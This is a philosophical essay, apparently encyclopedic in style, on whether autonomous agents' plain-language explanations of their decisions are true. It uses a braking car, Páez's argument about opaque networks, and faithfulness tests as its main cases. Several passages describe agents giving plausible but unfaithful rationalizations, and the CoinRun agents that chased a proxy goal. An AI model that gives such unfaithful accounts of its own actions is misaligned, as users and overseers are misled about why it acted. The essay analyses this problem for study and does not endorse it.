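# Natural-language explanations of autonomous agents' decisions, and whether they are factive

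## What it means for an agent's explanation to be factive

Autonomous agents are machines and programs that choose their own actions, such as driving systems, robots, game players, and language models that carry out tasks on a computer. Developers often make these agents produce a short text in ordinary language explaining what they did or are about to do. The text can read well but give the wrong reason. Philosophers call explanation factive, meaning an account counts as an explanation only if its statements are true. Researchers disagree about whether agents' texts meet that standard and whether they need to.

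A car with an automated driving system brakes, and its screen shows the sentence "I am slowing because a pedestrian is entering the crosswalk." That sentence explains the braking only if a pedestrian is entering the crosswalk, the car has detected her, and the car would not have braked without her. Each of these conditions can fail. Dirt on a camera lens can set off the pedestrian detector on an empty street. The system can miss a real pedestrian and slow for a speed-limit sign. Or it can detect her but brake for a red light, as it would have done with nobody there. A passenger who sees a woman on the crosswalk cannot tell either of the last two cases from one where the sentence is right.

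### Hempel's truth condition

The vocabulary for sorting out these failures comes from the philosophy of science. *The Logic of Explanation* (Hempel and Oppenheim, 1948) divides an explanation into an explanandum, the sentence describing the phenomenon, and an explanans, the sentences meant to account for it. In the car's case, the explanandum is "the car slowed" and the explanans is "a pedestrian is entering the crosswalk". The paper sets four requirements for a sound explanation: the explanandum must follow logically from the explanans, and the explanans must contain general laws, be testable by experiment or observation, and consist of true sentences. Later accounts of causal explanation mostly drop the requirement for laws, but only the truth requirement matters here.

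Hempel and Oppenheim considered a weaker version, which required only that the available evidence strongly support the explanans. They rejected it because an account would then be a correct explanation while the evidence favoured it and stop being one when the evidence turned against it, whereas people ordinarily conclude in such a case that it never was the explanation. Likewise, if an engineer later finds dirt on the car's lens and an empty street in the recording, the passenger had good grounds for believing the sentence on the screen, but it was never the explanation.

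The philosopher Marc Lange (2008) gave a similar answer on the AskPhilosophers website, where a reader had asked whether a butler's grudge could explain a murder the butler did not commit. Lange replied that one event can cause another only if both happened.

It also matters which fact the explanandum picks out. Hempel and Oppenheim pointed out that explaining an event means explaining some characteristic of it at a particular place and time, never all of its characteristics at once. A red light might explain why the car slowed, while the pedestrian explains why it slowed so abruptly. "I am slowing because..." doesn't specify which of these facts is being explained, so anyone testing the sentence has to settle that first.

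### What "because" adds

An explanation needs more than true sentences to be factive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* recounts an example from Wesley Salmon: men who regularly take birth control pills do not get pregnant, John Jones is a man who regularly takes them, and so John Jones does not get pregnant. Every sentence is true and the conclusion follows, but the pills do not explain why he does not get pregnant. Similarly, the car detected the pedestrian and braked, but the detection does not explain the braking, because the car braked for the red light. A causal explanation also claims that one thing happened because of another, and that claim must be true as well.

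James Woodward's interventionist theory gives the most usable account of the further claim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* summarizes it as the view that C causes E if and only if some possible intervention on C would change E or the probability of E. A causal explanation states how E depends on C and what value C actually had, and so answers what Woodward calls what-if-things-had-been-different questions. Jones's pills do not explain why he did not become pregnant, since he would not have become pregnant without them either.

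An intervention on C is a "surgical" change that alters E, if at all, only through C. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* lists Woodward's conditions for such a change. For example, suppose an engineer replays the car's recorded drive in a simulator with the pedestrian edited out.

- The edit alone must settle whether the input contains a pedestrian.
- The edit must not reach the brakes by another route. If it leaves a strange blur on the road and the system reacts to the blur, the test is spoiled, much as a drug trial is spoiled when patients recover because someone gave them a pill and not because of what was in it.
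- Nothing that affects braking by another route may decide which recordings the engineer edits. Picking only drives with green lights would break this rule.
- Other causes of braking, such as the car's speed and the traffic light, must stay as they were.

If the car now drives on through, the pedestrian made the difference.

The reason to set a factor instead of just observing it is that the two can give different answers. The encyclopedia's example is a barometer. Low air pressure causes both a low reading and a storm, so the reading predicts the storm, meaning P(storm | reading) differs from P(storm). But if someone moves the needle by hand, the storm is no more likely than before. In the computer scientist Judea Pearl's notation, this is P(storm | do(reading)) = P(storm), where "do" marks a value set by an intervention. Driving logs can mislead in the same way. Pedestrians tend to cross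 when cars have a red light, so a system that obeys traffic lights but cannot detect pedestrians will still brake more often when pedestrians are present.

The causal effect of a factor also depends on the circumstances. With B for the background circumstances, the encyclopedia defines the effect of changing X from x′ to x as the difference

Y(do x, B) − Y(do x′, B).

Let Y be 1 if the car brakes and 0 if it does not, and let X be the pedestrian's presence. At a green light, the difference X makes to Y is 1 − 0 = 1. At a red light it is 1 − 1 = 0, so the same sentence on the screen is now wrong. But if the car would have braked for either the light or the pedestrian alone, removing just one changes nothing, and neither qualifies as a cause under this simple test. An engineer would have to vary the two together, or ask about something more specific, such as how hard the car braked.

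*Position: Explainable AI is Causality in Disguise* (2026) sets a higher standard. It counts an answer to "why this decision?" as accurate and complete only if it matches what the true causal model predicts. That prediction is made by inferring the background conditions from what actually happened, changing the input, and computing the new outcome. The paper argues that the true model is both sufficient and necessary for answering six kinds of question correctly, but this requirement applies to a system that must answer all six. A sentence explaining one act of braking has to be right about much less, and an engineer with a simulator can check it without having the whole model.

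### Justified, plausible, faithful

People also use "because" to justify. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, explaining why one made a decision can mean offering a justification for it, which differs from explaining why something happened. A pedestrian in the crosswalk is an excellent reason to brake, whatever made the car brake. The sentence on the screen may therefore be enough to judge whether the car behaved well, even in the red-light case, but it doesn't help predict what the car will do tomorrow at a green light.

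Machine-learning researchers make the same distinction. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023), a paper on systems that answer questions about images, quotes Camburu's definition of faithfulness as how accurately an explanation describes the model's decision-making. It warns against confusing a faithful explanation with a sound argument for the right answer, since a model can give a correct argument for an answer it reached in a different way.

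Faithful explanations are usually contrasted with plausible ones. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. In the paper's example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome in that case, because the judge acts on it.

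Faithfulness and factivity are closely related but different. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) describes a faithful explanation as one that correctly reports which features a model relies on, so faithfulness concerns the model. The car's explanation, "A pedestrian is entering the crosswalk," is about the street. If dirt on the lens triggered the detector, that explanation is false, even though it points to the internal state that made the car brake. "My detector registered a pedestrian" would be both true and faithful. If the detector instead missed a real pedestrian and the car braked for another reason, the car's explanation would be true of the street but unrelated to the braking.

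### Páez's claim and three ways to read it

In *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, the philosopher Andrés Páez (2019) argues that natural-language explanations are "not factive, regardless of how plausible they appear". He takes the condition for being factive from Hempel. The explanans and explanandum must both be true or, for philosophers who think explanations relate events rather than statements, both events must have occurred. His paper concerns opaque models, such as large neural networks, whose computation people cannot follow by inspection. He describes natural-language explanations as especially common in interactions with autonomous agents. In his view, they tell people which features mattered most to a decision, and no other method gets nearer to the causal accounts that scientists and ordinary people give. But he adds that some may be rationalizations,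 reasons made up to fit an action. He discusses them in one paragraph, which reports no experiment comparing such an explanation with the decision behind it. The paragraph relies on his general argument that nobody has the kind of access to an opaque model that a true causal explanation would need.

"Not factive" could mean several things here, and Páez does not separate them.

It could mean that the texts are false, so that the car's sentence, for example, misstates why the car braked. Taken literally, this is what his wording means, but his argument supports only a weaker claim. If nobody can find out why the car braked, nobody can confirm the car's explanation, though it may still be true.

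A weaker claim is that the way these explanations are produced does not guarantee that they are true. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a system in which a separate component, trained on explanations that people wrote, generates the explanation. They say that plausibility dominates in such a system and that there is "no faithfulness guarantee". Some of its sentences may well be true, but by coincidence. Páez's clause about plausibility fits this weaker claim best.

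Or the claim could be that, in practice, people give and accept such texts without requiring them to be true, and that this is fine for some purposes. Páez argues for something like this in much of his paper. He wants researchers to aim at understanding, which he thinks is compatible with some falsehood, and he gives the example of subway maps, which are easier to use because they distort distances. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) similarly argues that a completely accurate account of a complex model would be as opaque as the model, so any account people can use will contain some falsehood, as idealized models in science do. Lange also grants that people credit theories with explaining things even when the theories assume frictionless planes.

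However, the comparison with idealization seems weak when the explanation is only one line long. A frictionless plane leaves out something that hardly affects the result, but a sentence that names the pedestrian when the car braked for the light gives the wrong cause. Páez himself says that a subway map must have the right number of lines and stations to be of any use. *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (2025), which draws on comments from AI experts, is more careful. It says that an explanation can mean something to a user without being faithful to the model or factually true, and that designers should not conflate these qualities.

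Later evidence bears on each of these claims differently. If interventions showed that nine in ten of an agent's stated reasons were correct, that would be strong evidence against the claim that such texts are false, but not against the claim that nothing guarantees their truth. To test for a guarantee, researchers have to interfere with whatever is supposed to tie the words to the decision and see whether the words change too. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues that a check on an explanation must be able to refute it, and cites earlier work on explanation methods whose output stayed the same after researchers randomized the model's weights. Those methods could not have been explaining anything about the model. Whether a practice requires truth depends on what people use the texts for. Studies of users can inform that question, although they show what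 people accept and not what they ought to accept.

Researchers don't observe the decision process directly, so they test faithfulness through proxies, and different proxies may capture different aspects of faithfulness, according to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026). *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (2023) is more critical, arguing that existing tests look only at a model's outputs and so measure whether those outputs agree with each other, without examining the inner process.

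### Reporting a cause and being one

Whether an explanation is true is a separate question from whether it helped cause the action. If a car prints its explanation half a second after it brakes, the explanation played no part in the braking, but everything in it may be true, including its claim about why the car braked. If the system instead writes the explanation first and then feeds it into the component that controls the brakes, the text may be a cause of the action and still be false. For example, the system might write "a pedestrian is entering the crosswalk" on an empty street and brake because it wrote that.

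Editing the pedestrian out of the camera images tests whether the text reports a cause of the agent's decision. To test whether the text itself is a cause of the decision, experimenters need to edit the text and leave the images unchanged. A positive result in either experiment does not imply a positive result in the other.

Definitions of faithfulness sometimes conflate an explanation's text with the reason it names. The survey *Towards Transparent AI* (2025) requires an explanation to capture the model's internal reasoning, and also requires the "identified rationale" to be causally linked to the output and contribute to it. If the rationale is the reason the text names, this is the ordinary requirement that a causal report be true. If the rationale is the text itself, an accurate log entry written after the event would count as unfaithful, which seems wrong.

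The timing and source of the text therefore matter a good deal. Some developers use a program that looks up the rule or plan that selected the action and puts it into words. Others train a model on explanations people have given for similar actions, so the text is linked to the agent's own decision through what people would have said. A model can also write its reason before it acts, in which case the action may depend on what it wrote, or after it acts, when the text can no longer influence that action. These approaches overlap. For example, a driving model that writes its reason before it steers may have learned its phrasing from human annotators.

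Writing about people, Hempel and Oppenheim warned that it is easy to explain an action by motives conjectured only after the action has taken place. They did not reject such explanations, but asked that the supposed motives be testable and that general laws connect motives of that kind with actions of that kind.

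## Whether an opaque agent can have a factive explanation at all

Páez bases his claim that agents' texts are not factive on a broader claim, that nobody can give a true causal explanation of what an opaque model does. If the broader claim is right, a better text generator won't make the car's sentence about the pedestrian any more factive. But his argument doesn't distinguish between several kinds of access to a model, and it mostly fails for an engineer who has the car's software and a recording of the drive. It is stronger as an argument about how much that engineer would understand.

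### The argument from access

Páez argues that explanations must be true, because otherwise Ptolemy's astronomy and the phlogiston theory of burning would count as explanations. Giving a true explanation requires finding out what is true, so theories of explanation assume that researchers have access to the inner workings of whatever they are explaining, or to the complete set of causes and probabilities relevant to it.

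Páez thinks opaque models block that access. A deep neural network passes its input through many layers of simple units, and training sets the weights, the numbers that determine how strongly one unit affects another. Someone can know all this about the car's network and still not know why it braked. He thinks examining every weight wouldn't help either, because nobody can trace a decision to particular causal paths through the hidden layers between input and output. He allows that people can give true explanations of a model's general design and purpose.

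In 2019 he supported this last step by pointing out that many such models are stochastic, since developers use randomness when they select data, train and evaluate. In *Axe the X in XAI*, a chapter in a 2026 volume, Páez adds that many different sets of weights would give equally accurate models, so nobody can verify which of them produced an output. He also argues that talk of causes inside a network is only an analogy, because what happens there is mathematics.

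### Explaining an output by listing the weights

The chapter responds to an earlier argument by Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020), in *What is Interpretability?*, that neural networks are explainable however complex they are. Suppose a law and some facts about a case together imply an outcome. Replacing the law with a hundred narrower laws that jointly imply it makes the explanation harder to understand, but the outcome is still implied. Erasmus and colleagues conclude that added complexity never stops something from being an explanation, and they apply this to four accounts of explanation from the philosophy of science.

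Their clearest case uses Hempel's covering-law model, in which general laws L and particular facts C imply the event E:

L₁, …, Lₙ and C₁, …, Cₖ; therefore E.

To explain why a network put an image in a certain class, they would list the network's architecture and weights, the image's pixel values, and the rule that the network outputs the most probable class. The classification can be calculated from that list. For the car, the list would contain the camera images and every weight in the network, and "brake" would follow from it.

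Páez replies that their thesis is either trivial or false. It is trivial if an explanation is whatever actually produced the output, known or unknown, because every output then has one. It is false, he says, if an explanation is a text that truthfully describes what produced the output, because people cannot always supply one. A single unexplainable prediction would be enough to refute "always", but Páez draws the much stronger conclusion that explanations in AI in general are "not even factual".

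He also objects that a list of weights contains no laws. Hempel required laws to be general and ruled out finite conjunctions of statements about particular things. A list of one network's weights is such a conjunction. Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, also doubt that a network instantiates a law, and add that the proposal has little to do with how researchers explain models. These seem good reasons not to call the list a covering-law explanation, but they are not reasons to doubt that it is true. Users also don't need laws. Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2019), in *Explaining Explanations in AI*, observe that people who ask about a model's decision want an everyday explanation, which requires at most the causal relationships among the model's variables.

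Hempel also allowed explanations that use statistical laws, which make an event highly probable. Erasmus and colleagues use such laws to explain why a network is accurate, but Páez regards that as a different thing to explain. Someone who knows that a good cat detector usually recognizes cats still doesn't know how it classified a particular photograph. Prasetya (2022) finds the general strategy of Erasmus and colleagues convincing, but argues that networks are not explainable on a fifth account, the unificationist one. On that account, explaining means bringing many phenomena under a few common patterns of argument.

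The list of weights escapes Páez's dilemma. It isn't trivial, because an engineer could print it out, and it is true if she copies the numbers correctly. But it doesn't show which factors mattered to a decision. Apart from the camera images, the list is the same for every decision the car makes, and a reader can't tell from it whether the pedestrian or the red light mattered. The argument about John Jones's pills had the same fault. So Erasmus and colleagues give good reason to think that a true account of the braking exists, but they don't show whether the sentence on the car's screen is one.

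### Randomness in training

Training a network twice with different random starting weights produces two different networks, but the car runs only one of them. Once that network's weights are fixed, the same input gives the same output each time, even though training started from random weights. Páez himself writes that a trained model "does not behave stochastically" when he explains why statistical laws cannot be about its parameters.

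Elsewhere in the same chapter he argues that no deterministic laws link inputs to outputs, partly because no class of inputs produces the correct decision every time. That reason concerns accuracy rather than determinism, since a deterministic network can mistake the same mailbox for a pedestrian on every run.

Some agents use randomness while they run. Language models, for example, usually draw each word from a probability distribution. An engineer can record the random numbers and replay the decision with one factor changed. Or she can run the agent many times and see whether changing the factor changes the probability of the action. Woodward's definition of a cause requires only such a change in probability.

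### Which weights produced the output

Páez's point about equivalent weights comes from statistics. A model is identifiable if a large enough training set could rule out all but one setting of its parameters, and neural networks often are not. A network with one hidden layer shows why:

f(x) = v₁σ(w₁·x) + … + vₘσ(wₘ·x).

Here x is the input, σ is a fixed nonlinear function, and each hidden unit j has incoming weights wⱼ and an outgoing weight vⱼ. Swapping two units, along with their weights, changes the order of the sum but not its total. Ten hidden units have 10! = 3,628,800 orderings that all compute the same function, so no amount of input-output data could distinguish them.

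This matters to someone trying to infer the weights from data, but the carmaker already has them in a file. Anyone who runs a network on their own computer can read off the value of every unit at every step, although Páez writes that there is no direct access to the hidden layers. The ordering also makes no difference to the explanation, since all 3,628,800 versions respond the same way when someone edits the pedestrian out of the picture.

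It is harder for outsiders to tell what a network is doing, because two equally accurate networks can compute different functions. One could brake for pedestrians and the other for red lights, and both could score well on a test set in which pedestrians and red lights nearly always appear together. A researcher who has only the driving logs can't tell which network is in the car. If the company lets her submit edited images, she can find out without seeing the weights. A passenger has neither the logs nor a way to submit images. So whether a model is opaque depends a good deal on who is asking and what its owner permits.

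Reading the weights is still not the same as understanding them, and Páez's point is stronger here. In a linear system each input contributes separately to the output, while in a nonlinear one the effect of changing an input depends on the values of all the others. Schuster and Boge cite earlier work by Boge, who describes weights as adjustable parameters with no content of their own. The engineer has to interpret these numbers to connect them to a word like "pedestrian", and she may interpret them wrongly. However, she can find out whether the pedestrian made a difference to this decision without interpreting the weights, by replaying the edited recording.

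### Whether a network contains causes

The remaining two accounts that Erasmus and colleagues apply to networks are causal. Salmon held that a causal process is continuous in space and time and can carry a mark, as a moving particle can, unlike a moving shadow. Causal interactions happen when such processes meet and alter each other. The New Mechanists explain a phenomenon by the entities and activities that regularly produce it, which are also located in space and time.

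Páez argues that neither account fits. A network's units pass each other numbers, which carry no energy or momentum. The computer's circuits do contain causal processes, but he sees no way to match them with the operations in the hidden layers. He also cites the philosopher Juan Durán's argument that each run of an algorithm uses a different set of physical parts.

The network running in the car is connected to the brakes, so it can cause things that a network written on paper cannot. Engineers can change its inputs and watch what the car does. An interventionist doesn't have to follow energy through the circuits, and it doesn't matter if another run would use other circuits, so long as removing the pedestrian would make the same difference. Páez concedes most of this. He says that a counterfactual theory such as Woodward's does not depend on physical laws, mechanisms or processes, and that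 it would have been the more natural choice for Erasmus and colleagues, who had rejected such theories as too pragmatic.

Not everyone accepts his view of mechanisms. Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, urge researchers to study the internal mechanisms of trained systems because other methods fail to show how these systems work as a whole. Buijsman (2026), by contrast, interprets explainable AI in non-causal terms in *Machine Learning Models as Mathematics*. But even if the relation between a network's input and output is purely mathematical, it is either true or false that the output depends on the pedestrian, so an explanation could be factive without being causal.

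### Knowing why and understanding why

Páez has further objections to counterfactual methods, which explain an output by finding a change in the input that would have altered it. Small changes in the input can produce drastically different explanations. The methods look for the closest alternative input that changes the output, but nobody has a principled way to choose a measure of closeness. They usually vary one input and hold the rest fixed, although inputs often affect each other in the world. He also says that genuine counterfactuals require laws or a fully specified causal model.

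The last requirement is easier to meet for a network than for almost anything else people try to explain, because the deployed network fully specifies how its output depends on its input. An engineer can therefore calculate what it would have done with a different image. The objection about independent inputs matters most for advice. A rejected loan applicant who takes a better-paid job may also move house and change her debts, so varying only her income gives a poor forecast. The objection matters less for explaining how the bank's model used the figures it received.

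Instability is a more serious problem, but it affects finding an explanation more than testing one. The car's sentence already names the pedestrian, so the engineer doesn't have to search for the nearest change that would have prevented the braking. The engineer still has to choose a comparison. An empty crosswalk and a pedestrian waiting on the sidewalk may give different results, and a badly edited image may make the network behave in ways it never would on a road.

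More interestingly, Páez complains that such methods show how to change the output but not why it changes. He makes the same complaint about methods that highlight the most relevant features: users "know what caused the output, but they do not understand why." He illustrates the difference with global warming. Someone who has heard on television that greenhouse gases are warming the Earth knows why it is warming, but doesn't understand why if they can't begin to say what would happen after an eruption the size of Krakatoa's.

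This distinction is reasonable, and it undermines the claim that opaque models rule out factive explanations. If people can know what caused an output, they can write it down, and the resulting sentence is true whether or not its readers can answer further questions. Páez doubts that the methods are dependable, and he may be right about many of them. But in 2019 he made a different objection, writing that machine learning makes a true causal explanation impossible in principle.

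### Models that are "true enough"

Instead, Páez wants researchers to pursue the kind of understanding that shows in what people can do with a system, such as predict its behaviour, fix it or game it. He recommends surrogate models, which are simple models, such as decision trees, built to approximate the outputs of a complex model. Surrogates are false of the models they imitate, but Páez calls them "true enough", a phrase he borrows from the philosopher Catherine Elgin. In the passage he quotes, Elgin says a model can be true enough because it is approximately true, departs from the truth only in respects that don't matter, or fails only in cases nobody cares about.

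He also quotes the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who says that explanations "must be wrong" because an explanation that matched the original model completely would equal it, and then nobody would need the original. Zerilli similarly says in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions* that the whole field has had to put interpretability ahead of completeness and even realism.

Rudin's remark applies to a simple model that stands in for a complex one across all its inputs, not to a statement about one decision. "The car slowed because a pedestrian was in the crosswalk" leaves out nearly everything about the network, but the omission doesn't make it false. *Abstraction, Explanation, and Effective Field Theories* (King 2025), a draft about physics, distinguishes abstraction, which leaves out truths, as when a physicist ignores the colour of a pendulum, from idealization, which introduces falsehoods.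 A one-line explanation has to abstract, but it can do so without idealizing.

Mittelstadt and colleagues compare surrogates with Newtonian physics, which engineers use every day but which breaks down at very large and very small scales. GPS satellites, for example, would be too inaccurate if their designers ignored general relativity. People need to know where an approximation holds to benefit from it without being misled.

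They illustrate the difficulty with an example. Someone believes a creature is a bee because it has six legs and four wings. If she learns that it has three wings, she will assume it lost one, but if she learns that it has two, she may decide it is a fly. She will accept that it is a spider only if it has eight legs and no wings. A linear surrogate, which assigns each feature a single weight, can't express how her belief depends on legs and wings together.

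Mittelstadt and colleagues conclude that these approximations are unlike the explanations people give each other, and they want methods that let people question and contest a decision. Páez accepts the comparison with scientific models but sees the resemblance as a strength, provided that users learn the approximations' limits. This condition is hard for a driving system to meet, because the sentence about the pedestrian appears on the screen without any indication of when it would stop being reliable.

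### The burned house and the bridge

Philosophers who think understanding can rest on falsehoods usually mean understanding of a whole subject, such as the climate. They are stricter about understanding why a single event happened. Páez discusses an example from the philosopher Duncan Pritchard, who imagines believing that vandals burned down his house when faulty wiring caused the fire. Pritchard says he would not understand why his house burned down.

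Páez answers with the example of an engineer who uses Newtonian physics to investigate why a bridge collapsed. Strictly speaking, the theory is false, yet it would be absurd to say that she can't understand why the bridge fell. His second example is an economist who explains a rise in inflation with a model that can't be literally true. He infers from these cases that understanding why something happened must be factive only in simple situations, where someone can analyse all the relevant causes, and that machine learning is not such a situation.

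But Pritchard has the wrong cause, whereas the engineer may have exactly the right one, say a bolt that had rusted through, and be wrong only in using a slightly inaccurate theory of how forces act. If she blamed an overloaded truck instead, her explanation would fail just as Pritchard's does, and using Einstein's theory instead of Newton's wouldn't fix it.

King offers a way to tell when a simplification is harmless. If a detailed model M explains an event, a simpler model M′ also explains it as long as M′ is an abstraction of M and the event still follows from M′. The detailed model shows which details are safe to drop. Relativity, for instance, shows that the corrections to Newton are far too small to matter to a bridge. Whether a simplification is harmless also depends on what is being explained. The mass of a pendulum's string may matter to some questions about the pendulum but not to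 others.

Suppose the car's screen gives the distance to the pedestrian as 12 metres when it was 12.3. The figure is false, but the error doesn't matter to why the car braked if it would have braked at either distance. It might matter to why the car braked so hard. But if the screen names a red light as the cause when it was a pedestrian, or the reverse, the explanation isn't a simplified version of the truth, because rounding or omitting details can't turn one cause into the other.

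King warns that his rule gives no assurance when nobody knows the detailed model. This could help Páez, since someone who can't consult the network can't show that a simplification of it is harmless. But the carmaker can run the network that made the decision, so it is again better placed than the engineer at the bridge, who has to reconstruct the collapse from the wreckage.

### Explaining without knowing

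Besides what makes an explanation true, we can ask what a speaker must know or believe to explain something properly. In *Helping others to understand*, Gaszczyk argues against earlier accounts on which a proper explanation must consist of truths and must express or produce knowledge. He proposes the norm that an explanation is proper only if it puts the audience in a position to understand the subject.

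Gaszczyk supports his view with two kinds of case. In the first, a creationist teaches evolution accurately out of a sense of duty, and her students gain understanding although she doesn't believe what she tells them. In the second, a primary-school teacher says that humans descended from apes. He knows this is false, since humans and great apes share a common ancestor, but his pupils still understand something about evolution as a result. Gaszczyk says the same of a teacher who uses Bohr's model of the atom, in which electrons travel around the nucleus in circles. He requires an explanation to have some basis in the facts, and he looks for that basis in such things as correct predictions and successful applications. He rejects creationism as an explanation of evolution because it has no such basis.

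On Gaszczyk's account, an audience can come to understand something from a speaker who doesn't believe it, as in the creationist's case. This is relevant to machines such as cars, which some people may suspect can't explain anything because they don't understand or believe anything. Gaszczyk also holds that a defective explanation is still an explanation, even though it breaks the norm. Páez, following Hempel, would not call it an explanation. This part of their disagreement is about the word "explanation", since Gaszczyk is describing a speech act and Páez a standard of success.

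Gaszczyk's argument about teachers offers less support for an agent's explanation when it names the wrong cause. He restricts his proposal to understanding a whole subject, and notes that philosophers generally consider understanding why to be factive. An agent's one-line reason is usually closer to an example he takes from the philosopher Stephen Grimm. Someone arrives late for work, a colleague asks why, and the answer is "Traffic." If that is true, the one word is enough for the colleague to understand why. If the speaker actually overslept, it gives the colleague no understanding, and there is no larger body of truth about lateness that it could introduce.

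### Post-hoc explanation since 2024

*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* proposes "bounded factivity" as a standard for post-hoc methods, which explain a model after it has been trained. Under this standard, an explanation should be true within limits that its users acknowledge and test. The paper's example is a study of type 2 diabetes by Klein and colleagues, who trained models on images of pancreas tissue and used explanation methods to see what the models relied on. The results suggested a role for fat cells near the islets, the clusters of cells that make insulin. The researchers then measured the distances and found that islets were significantly closer to fat cells in patients with diabetes, after controlling for age, sex and body mass.

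In that example, the evidence for the finding about the pancreas comes mostly from the measurements, which would support it even if the explanation methods had misdescribed the model. The paper also doesn't cover generative models and explicitly leaves open what bounds would be sufficient. Its standard is therefore hard to apply to a driving system or a language-model agent that writes its own reasons.

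*Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* explains why the measurements were necessary. Researchers judge a model's reliability by comparing its predictions with outcomes, and an explanation's faithfulness by comparing it with the model. Neither comparison examines how the phenomenon itself works, so even a perfectly faithful explanation of a perfectly reliable model would leave open whether the model reaches its answers in the way nature does. This is a strong objection to drawing conclusions about biology from a neural network, but it has little force against explanations of an agent's decisions, because people want those to explain the model's own behaviour.

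It is harder to establish that an explanation is faithful. Schuster and Boge want different methods to agree before anyone trusts their results, but they warn that the methods may all agree and still be wrong. They therefore first require each method to give consistent results across closely related cases. Even a consistent method can be wrong, and researchers usually have no correct explanation to check its results against.

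*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* cites other results that count against its own position. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that popular methods for scoring the importance of features can do no better than random guessing at inferring how a neural network behaves. Other researchers proved that finding explanations that are both simple and faithful is computationally intractable for most non-trivial models. These results are better evidence of blocked access than Páez's argument, because they apply even to people who have the model's weights.

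Opacity makes an explanation hard to find, but an engineer can still test the one given in an agent's text by running the model again with the stated reason removed. If the text states that a car braked for a pedestrian, she may discover that it would have braked without the pedestrian and still not know why it braked.

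## How a text can name a salient feature that is not the cause

A feature is salient if it stands out to an observer or tends to accompany an agent's decision. A stated reason can name such a feature and fit nearly every decision the agent makes, even if the feature has no effect on those decisions.

### The red light and the car in front

Suppose an engineer has recordings of 1,000 scenes at junctions, 400 of them with a red light. The car in front brakes in 360 of those 400 scenes and in 40 of the other 600. Her driving agent brakes when, and only when, the brake lights of the car in front come on. A separate component writes "because the light is red" whenever the agent stops and the camera shows a red light.

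| | Agent stops | Agent drives on | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red light | 360 | 40 | 400 |
| No red light | 40 | 560 | 600 |

The sentence fits 360 of the 400 stops, or 90%. The agent also stops in 90% of the scenes with a red light and in fewer than 7% of the others, so anyone reading the logs would probably conclude that it obeys traffic lights.

The engineer then edits the recordings. When she erases the red light from the 360 images, the agent still stops every time. When she restores the light and erases the brake lights of the car in front, the agent drives on every time. So the sentence is false as an account of how the agent responds to its camera, and the agent wouldn't stop for a red light with no car ahead. The 40 scenes in which it followed another car through a red light were already some evidence against the sentence.

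Now suppose she could turn the real light green in the 400 red-light scenes. If the light is all that distinguishes these scenes from the other 600, drivers in front would brake as rarely as they do elsewhere, and the expected number of stops would fall from 360 to

400 × 40/600 ≈ 27.

So at least about 333 of the 360 stops depended on the real light, which made the driver in front brake. The drop would be smaller if the red-light scenes also had denser traffic, since drivers there would then brake more often regardless of the light.

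Whether the sentence is factive therefore depends on what it is meant to explain. It correctly explains to a passenger why the line of cars, including hers, has stopped, but it is the wrong answer for an inspector who asks what in the camera image made the agent brake. Most passengers would probably take it to mean that the car responds to red lights, which is the false reading.

### Where the correlation comes from

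In this example the real light is a common cause. It puts a red patch in the camera image and makes the driver in front brake, so the patch and the brake lights usually appear together although neither affects the other.

Features can also occur together because one causes the other. *Architecting and Visualizing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models* (2021) describes agents that learned to play Pong, a video game in which two paddles hit a ball back and forth. One programmed opponent followed the ball at all times, so the ball's movement caused its paddle to move. Another followed the ball only when it was approaching, and otherwise moved up or down at random. The paper suggests that agents trained against the first opponent tend to cope poorly with new conditions because they use its paddle as an additional indicator of where the ball is.

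Sometimes features occur together only because of how the training environment was designed. In the platform game CoinRun, the coin was always at the end of the level during training. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) reports that when di Langosco and colleagues moved the coin, trained agents still headed for the end of the level. An observer could have explained every training run by writing "it is going for the coin", and nothing in those runs would have contradicted that explanation.

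### Necessity, sufficiency and actual cause

Erasing a feature tests whether it was necessary for the agent's action, and adding it to scenes that lack it tests whether it is sufficient. The brake lights of the car in front were necessary, and they are also sufficient, because painting them into any of the 600 scenes where the agent drove on would make it stop. The red patch fails both tests. Many features are harder to classify. For example, when a car would brake for either a red light or a pedestrian and both are present, each is sufficient but neither is necessary.

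A threshold can produce the opposite pattern, in which a less salient feature is a cause. Suppose the car brakes when a danger score reaches 1, and the score rises by 0.5 for brake lights ahead, 0.4 for a short gap and 0.2 for a wet road. All three together give 1.1, and removing any one brings the score below 1, so each feature is necessary in this scene and none is sufficient alone. A method that ranks features by how much they move the score would put the wet road last, even though the car would not have braked if the road had been dry.

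The definition of actual cause that Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl first published in 2001 covers such cases. An actual cause is a cause of one particular event, as opposed to a general tendency such as smoking causing cancer. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, gives a simpler version. The modeller describes a situation with variables and with equations for how they depend on each other. A set of facts is then an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

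- The facts and the outcome all occurred.
- The outcome would not have occurred had those facts been different, perhaps with some other variables held at the values they actually had.
- No smaller part of the set passes the same test.

In Halpern's main example, lightning strikes a forest, an arsonist drops a lit match, and the forest burns down. If the fire needed both, each is a cause. If either would have been enough, each is still a cause under the earlier versions of the definition, but under the 2015 version the two together are the cause and each is part of it. The car would have braked for either the light or the pedestrian, so under the 2015 version "because of the pedestrian" names part of the cause. It seems fairer to call that sentence incomplete than false.

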